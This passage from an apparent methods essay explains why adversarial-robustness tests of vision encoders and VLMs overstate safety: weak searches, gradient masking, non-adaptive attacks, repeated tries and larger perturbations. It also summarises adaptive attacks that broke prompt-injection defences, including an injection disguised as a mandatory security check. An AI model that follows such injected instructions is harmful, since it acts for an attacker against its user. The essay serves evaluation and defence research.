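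1. The search finds most of the harmful changes that exist.
2. The loss it minimises measures the harm in question.
3. The attack takes the model's defence into account.
4. Attackers will not try more often than the evaluator did.
5. Attackers will only use changes of the kind and size that the evaluator tested.

### A search that misses harmful changes

Xia and colleagues attacked the same smoothed encoders with plain PGD and with APGD, which adjusts its step size during the search. Both attacks were designed to lower the similarity between the altered and the clean features. The table gives the share of images whose features stayed similar (σ = 0.5).

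| Encoder | PGD, ℓ2 budget 4 | APGD, budget 4 | PGD, budget 8 | APGD, budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 98.8% | 58.2% | 79.8% | 5.4% |
| SigLIP 2 | 97.8% | 45.8% | 80.0% | 2.4% |
| EVA-CLIP | 8.4% | 5.0% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

On CLIP at budget 8, PGD succeeded on 20.2% of the images and APGD on 94.6%, so PGD broke at most 21% of the images that could be broken. At budget 4, that share was at most 3%. If Xia and colleagues had run only PGD, CLIP would have looked almost unbreakable at budget 4.

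How strong an attack is on one model doesn't show how strong it will be on another. On EVA-CLIP, PGD did nearly as well as APGD. An evaluator who had tried PGD only on that encoder would have had good reason to trust it, and would then have badly overestimated the robustness of the other two encoders.

APGD can also fall short, depending on how the evaluator runs it. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) tested two attacks on versions of LLaVA-1.5 with different vision encoders, using an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The simpler attack ran APGD for 100 steps against one correct caption per image, at half precision, which saves computation but can round small gradients to zero. The stronger attack, APGD-Ensemble, used several correct captions and then switched to higher precision for the images that had resisted. The table shows a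 standard caption-quality score, averaged over two collections of photographs.

| Encoder in LLaVA | No attack | APGD | APGD-Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 |

FARE and AdvXLCLIP-L are both encoders trained on attacked images, but AdvXLCLIP-L learned from far more image–text pairs. With FARE, LLaVA seems to keep 45% of its score under the simpler attack but keeps only 15% under the stronger one.

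Malik and colleagues also retested a defence that changes only the prompt, for example by warning the model that someone may have altered the image. An earlier team had found that such prompts make ordinary VLMs more robust, but had used the simpler APGD attack. Under APGD-Ensemble, the prompts made LLaVA with its ordinary encoder only marginally more robust.

### A loss that measures something else

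An attack can minimise its loss very well without causing the harm being measured. At a budget of 16, APGD displaced the features that Xia and colleagues' smoothed CLIP encoder produced for almost every image. Yet the accuracy of the classifier on top of the encoder stayed between 86.2% and 87.0% at every budget from 0.5 to 16. That accuracy barely changed over a 32-fold increase in the budget suggests that the attack wasn't pushing towards wrong labels.

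This can happen because any turn away from the clean features improves the feature attack's objective, even a turn at right angles to both the correct class and its closest rival. Suppose the clean features have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the correct class and 0.2 with the rival, and the two classes have a similarity of 0.1 with each other. Turning the features 66 degrees at right angles to both classes shrinks the scores in proportion, to 0.32 and 0.08, so the label stays correct. Turning them straight towards the rival changes the label after only about 30 degrees.

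To test the classifier, an evaluator would need an attack that lowers the correct class's score relative to that of the highest-scoring incorrect class. The figures for the feature attack show only that the classifier withstands changes designed for a different purpose.

The simpler attack by Malik and colleagues has a milder form of the same problem. It makes one correct caption improbable, but the model may still give another correct one.

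### A low rate with several possible explanations

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked four open VLMs through their vision encoders alone. They formed 1,000 random pairs of ImageNet photographs and ran 50 search steps per pair, altering one photograph to move its features towards those of the other, the target. A language model then judged whether the VLM's description of the altered photograph matched the target. They used three ℓ∞ budgets of about 13/255, 26/255 and 51/255.

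| Model | Targeted, 13/255 | Targeted, 26/255 | Targeted, 51/255 | Untargeted, 13/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision 3.2 | 41.2% | 47.1% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM | 26.4% | 27.7% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 9.2% | 20.9% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

Zini and colleagues describe Phi-3.5-Vision as highly robust to targeted attacks. That may be true, but the untargeted attack succeeded on at least 93% of the images at every budget, so the model's features are easy to disturb. Moving them toward a chosen target might be much harder in this model, or this particular attack might be bad at doing so.

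The attack may have been weak for several reasons. It ran for only 50 steps, and Schlarmann and Hein's targeted ASR on OpenFlamingo rose from 12% after 100 steps to 83% after 5,000. VLMs also expose their image features at different points, so Zini's team had to adapt the attack to each model, and a poor choice of layer would weaken it. Their pseudocode moves each pixel in proportion to the raw gradient, although the method they name normally uses only the gradient's sign. If their code follows the pseudocode, an encoder with small gradients gets small steps, and a larger perturbation budget makes little difference.

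The 2% could be the base rate, meaning the match rate when the pixels are unchanged. That rate would stay about the same at every budget, as Phi's results do.

Three further runs would help explain a low attack success rate. Scoring the model's descriptions of the unaltered photographs would give the base rate, and scoring its descriptions of the target photographs would give the highest rate possible under the same judge. Attacking the whole model for thousands of steps, with a chosen text as the target, would show whether the original attack failed because it was optimized only against the encoder.

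### Defences that hide the gradient

Gradient-based attacks use the gradient to find harmful changes to an image, and a defence can make the gradient useless without removing those changes. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before the model receives the image. Values of 100 and 101 both become 96, so the calculated gradient is zero and PGD never moves from its starting point. Yet an attacker with a budget of 16 can raise the value from 100 to 113, which rounds to 128. To find such changes, the attacker only needs to leave out the rounding when computing the gradient and put it back when testing the image.

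Athalye and colleagues (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference that claimed security against attackers with full access and had no certificates. Seven of them relied on spoiled gradients, and the team developed ways around each type. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), there are three types:

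- A step such as rounding, or a numerical problem, can make the gradient missing or wrong.
- Random changes to the network or the input can make the gradient random.
- A defence that feeds a network's output back into a network many times can make the gradient vanish or explode.

Smoothing adds fresh noise to every query, so the gradients are random. Suppose that for one pixel value the true gradient, averaged over all possible noise, is 0.1, and the gradient from a single noisy copy varies around it with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker moves the pixel according to the gradient's sign. With one copy per step, the sign is right 54% of the time. Averaging over 100 copies raises this to 84%, and averaging over 400 raises it to 98%. With 400 copies per step, an attack of 100 steps takes 40,000 gradient computations instead of 100. An evaluator who averages over too few copies may get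 a low attack success rate because the gradients are noisy, and wrongly attribute it to the defence's robustness.

Malik and colleagues tested a defence that adds random noise to the image before an ordinary LLaVA receives it. The noise raised LLaVA's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders, and the gain held when the attacker averaged the loss over many noisy copies. But the gain did not extend to attackers who know the whole system and adapt fully to it, and the team recommends the noise only as a practical defence against attackers with less information. Averaging over the noise is therefore necessary but not sufficient for testing a random defence.

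The measurements suggest why the noise helped. Adding more of it raised the similarity between the features of an attacked image and those of its clean original from 0.53 to 0.71. The attack had moved the features to a place where small disturbances pushed them back toward those of the clean image, and an attack that doesn't account for the noise isn't optimized to find a more stable place.

These results bear on the ASR of 0.2% that Xia and colleagues measured for FOA-Attack on smoothed LLaVA. They gave the attacker full access but ran each attack in its original best configuration, which other teams had chosen for undefended models. Tuning the loss, the number of steps and the number of noisy copies to the smoothed encoder might raise that rate.

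### Attacks designed for the defence

Existing attacks were designed without knowledge of a new defence, so testing against them does not show how it would fare against an adaptive attack, which is designed to exploit its weak point. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) traces this lesson through a decade of work on images, including the 2018 study and another by Tramèr and colleagues in 2020. In that decade, variants of known, simple attacks regularly broke defences published at top conferences.

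Nasr's team then tested 12 defences for language models. Some target jailbreaks, and others target prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text the model reads for the user. The papers introducing most of these defences had reported an ASR near zero. The team ran a loop that proposes attack texts, scores the model's responses, keeps the best texts and updates the next proposals. For each defence, it chose the search method it thought most likely to work and used a lot of computing power. The ASR exceeded 90% for most of the defences.

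Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special symbols, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. These defences had ASRs as low as 1% against a benchmark's fixed set of attacks, but the adaptive search reached more than 95% against both. Participants in a contest of over 500 people found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching. One successful attack presented the attacker's instructions as a security check that the model had to complete before the user's task. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this, because the model follows the attacker's instructions as a step towards carrying out that request.

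The study is limited as evidence about VLMs because its attacks were in text, where gradient methods are still unreliable and people often do better than programs. Nasr and colleagues note that for images, simple programs such as PGD break defences far more effectively than any person could. They also tested whether a defence can fail at all and assumed plentiful computing power, so their results don't measure how much harder a defence makes an attack. The study's main lesson still applies to images, because a fixed set of altered images, like a fixed set of prompts, doesn't adapt to the defence.

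An attacker can have full access to a model without adapting the attack to its defence, as in the threat model of *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026). This VLM defence rewords the user's question several times, splits each version into simple questions about the image, and combines the answers, for example by a vote. Xu, Luo and Liu assume an attacker with full access to the model and call these the most challenging conditions, but their attacker computes the altered image against the original question, before the defence changes it.

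An attacker who knows about the rewording can, for example, average the loss over many rewordings, as attackers do with noise. The attacker can also match the image's features to those of a target image, as AttackVLM and its successors do, because that loss doesn't depend on the question. High accuracy in the setting that Xu and colleagues describe would show that the defence withstands attackers who don't expect it, but would be weak evidence that it withstands attackers who do.

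### One success in many tries

An evaluator usually counts one try per image, while an attacker can try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Tries | At least one success, if each try succeeds 1% of the time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

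The formula assumes that chance decides each try afresh. This is plausible if the model picks its words at random, if a defence draws new noise, or if the attacker computes a new image each time. It is wrong if the outcome depends mostly on the image. An average ASR of 1% can come from very different situations:

| What lies behind an ASR of 1% | ASR after 100 tries per image |
|---|---|
| Every image has a 1% chance per try | 63% |
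| Half of the images have a 2% chance, the rest none | 43% |
| One image in 100 always fails, the rest never | 1% |

The first row is the maximum for independent repetitions of the same attack. An attacker can exceed it by learning from failures to improve later attempts. An evaluator can find out which row is closest by querying the model with each altered image many times. Smoothed LLaVA's ASR of 0.2% corresponds to one success in 500 images. If every image had this chance on every query, an attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 500 queries.

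Even if no attack succeeds in a test, the true success rate may be above zero. With no successes in 100 tries, the 95% interval for the success rate reaches up to 3.6%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 tries has a 97.5% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that an attacker with 1,000 tries has at most a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, an evaluator would need about 72,000 independent tries without a success.

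The number of tries also grows when many people ask about the same image. If 10,000 users ask a model about a posted image and the ASR is 1%, the model will mislead 100 of them on average, even if the outcomes aren't independent.

### Changes outside the tested range

Encoders trained on attacked images often resist changes about as large as those in their training but fail against larger ones. Malik and colleagues trained their FARE encoder with a budget of 4/255, then ran a targeted APGD attack for 10,000 steps on 25 photographs, with three target captions for each. LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder gave the attacker's caption almost every time. With FARE, it resisted some of the attacks at 4/255, but most succeeded at 8/255. A test that stopped at 4/255 would have missed this, and an attacker has no reason to stop there, since a change of 8/255 is still hard to notice in many photographs.

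LLaVA with AdvXLCLIP-L resisted the targeted attacks at both budgets. This low ASR is much better evidence of robustness than the 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision, because the search was 200 times as long, it aimed at the model's text output, and the same attack had broken the version with CLIP. However, the test used only 25 photographs and covered only targeted attacks. The untargeted APGD-Ensemble attack cut the same model's caption score from 96.1 to 41.6.

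Attacks can differ from the tested ones in kind as well as in size. A test that makes faint changes to every pixel does not cover patches, readable text or entirely new images, however strong its attack is.

### What attack tests offer that proofs do not

Despite these weaknesses, a successful attack proves that a model is vulnerable, which a certificate can't do. Anyone with the altered image and the model can check the result, and a poor search can't produce a false success, though a mistake by the judge can. Errors in an attack test therefore mostly make a model look safer than it is, so a very low ASR deserves more scrutiny than a high one.

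An attack also tests the system that people use. Nobody has a certificate for LLaVA with eight noisy copies per image and free text as output, but an evaluator can attack it directly. The test includes the effects of rounding errors, image resizing and safety filters without any extra theory. Outsiders can also attack closed models, but they can't compute certificates for them because they don't control the noise or the network.

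Tests can also show a benefit where the proof guarantees none, as they did for smoothed LLaVA at 16/255. That benefit will probably hold against an attacker who reuses published methods, though it might not against one who studies the defence.

Failed attacks can add up to serious evidence of robustness. Nasr and colleagues write that in computer security, a defence counts as robust if the strongest human attackers, with large computing budgets, can't reliably get past it. Much of the trust in cryptography rests on such failed attacks. But those attackers know the full design and have strong reasons to break it. The designers of a new VLM defence have less reason to break their own work, and a few days of computing is far less than breaking a modern cipher would take.

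### Checks that make a low rate more convincing

An evaluator can make a low ASR stronger evidence with a few additional runs:

- Raise the budget until the attack succeeds on almost every image. At 255/255 the attacker can simply submit the target image, so a low rate there means that the search is broken. On smoothed LLaVA, going from 16/255 to 32/255 raised the ASR from 0.2% to 24.2%, which shows that the attack can work against the defence. On Phi-3.5-Vision, the rate didn't rise at all.
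- Run the same attack on the undefended model. A high ASR there shows that the program works, although it doesn't show that the attack has much power against the defence.
- Add steps and random restarts until the ASR stops rising, then switch to a different search method and loss.
- Compare strong attacks with ones that should be weaker. A single step shouldn't beat many steps, random changes shouldn't beat a gradient search, and an attacker without access to the model shouldn't beat one with full access. According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), black-box successes where white-box attacks fail are a strong indication of hidden gradients.
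- Attack the result that the evaluation reports, whether that is a label, a caption or a harmful answer, and give the untargeted rate alongside the targeted one.
- Compute gradients through the whole defence. If the defence is random, average over more and more noisy copies until the ASR stops rising.
- Query the model repeatedly with each altered image and report the ASR by number of tries.
- Let people who didn't build the defence try to break it, with the code, the weights and enough time.

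Researchers had begun to treat the absence of five common warning signs as sufficient evidence that a defence wasn't hiding its gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) found that the five signs don't cover every case. A defence that injects random noise into a network can show none of them and still appear robust because the attack couldn't follow the gradient.
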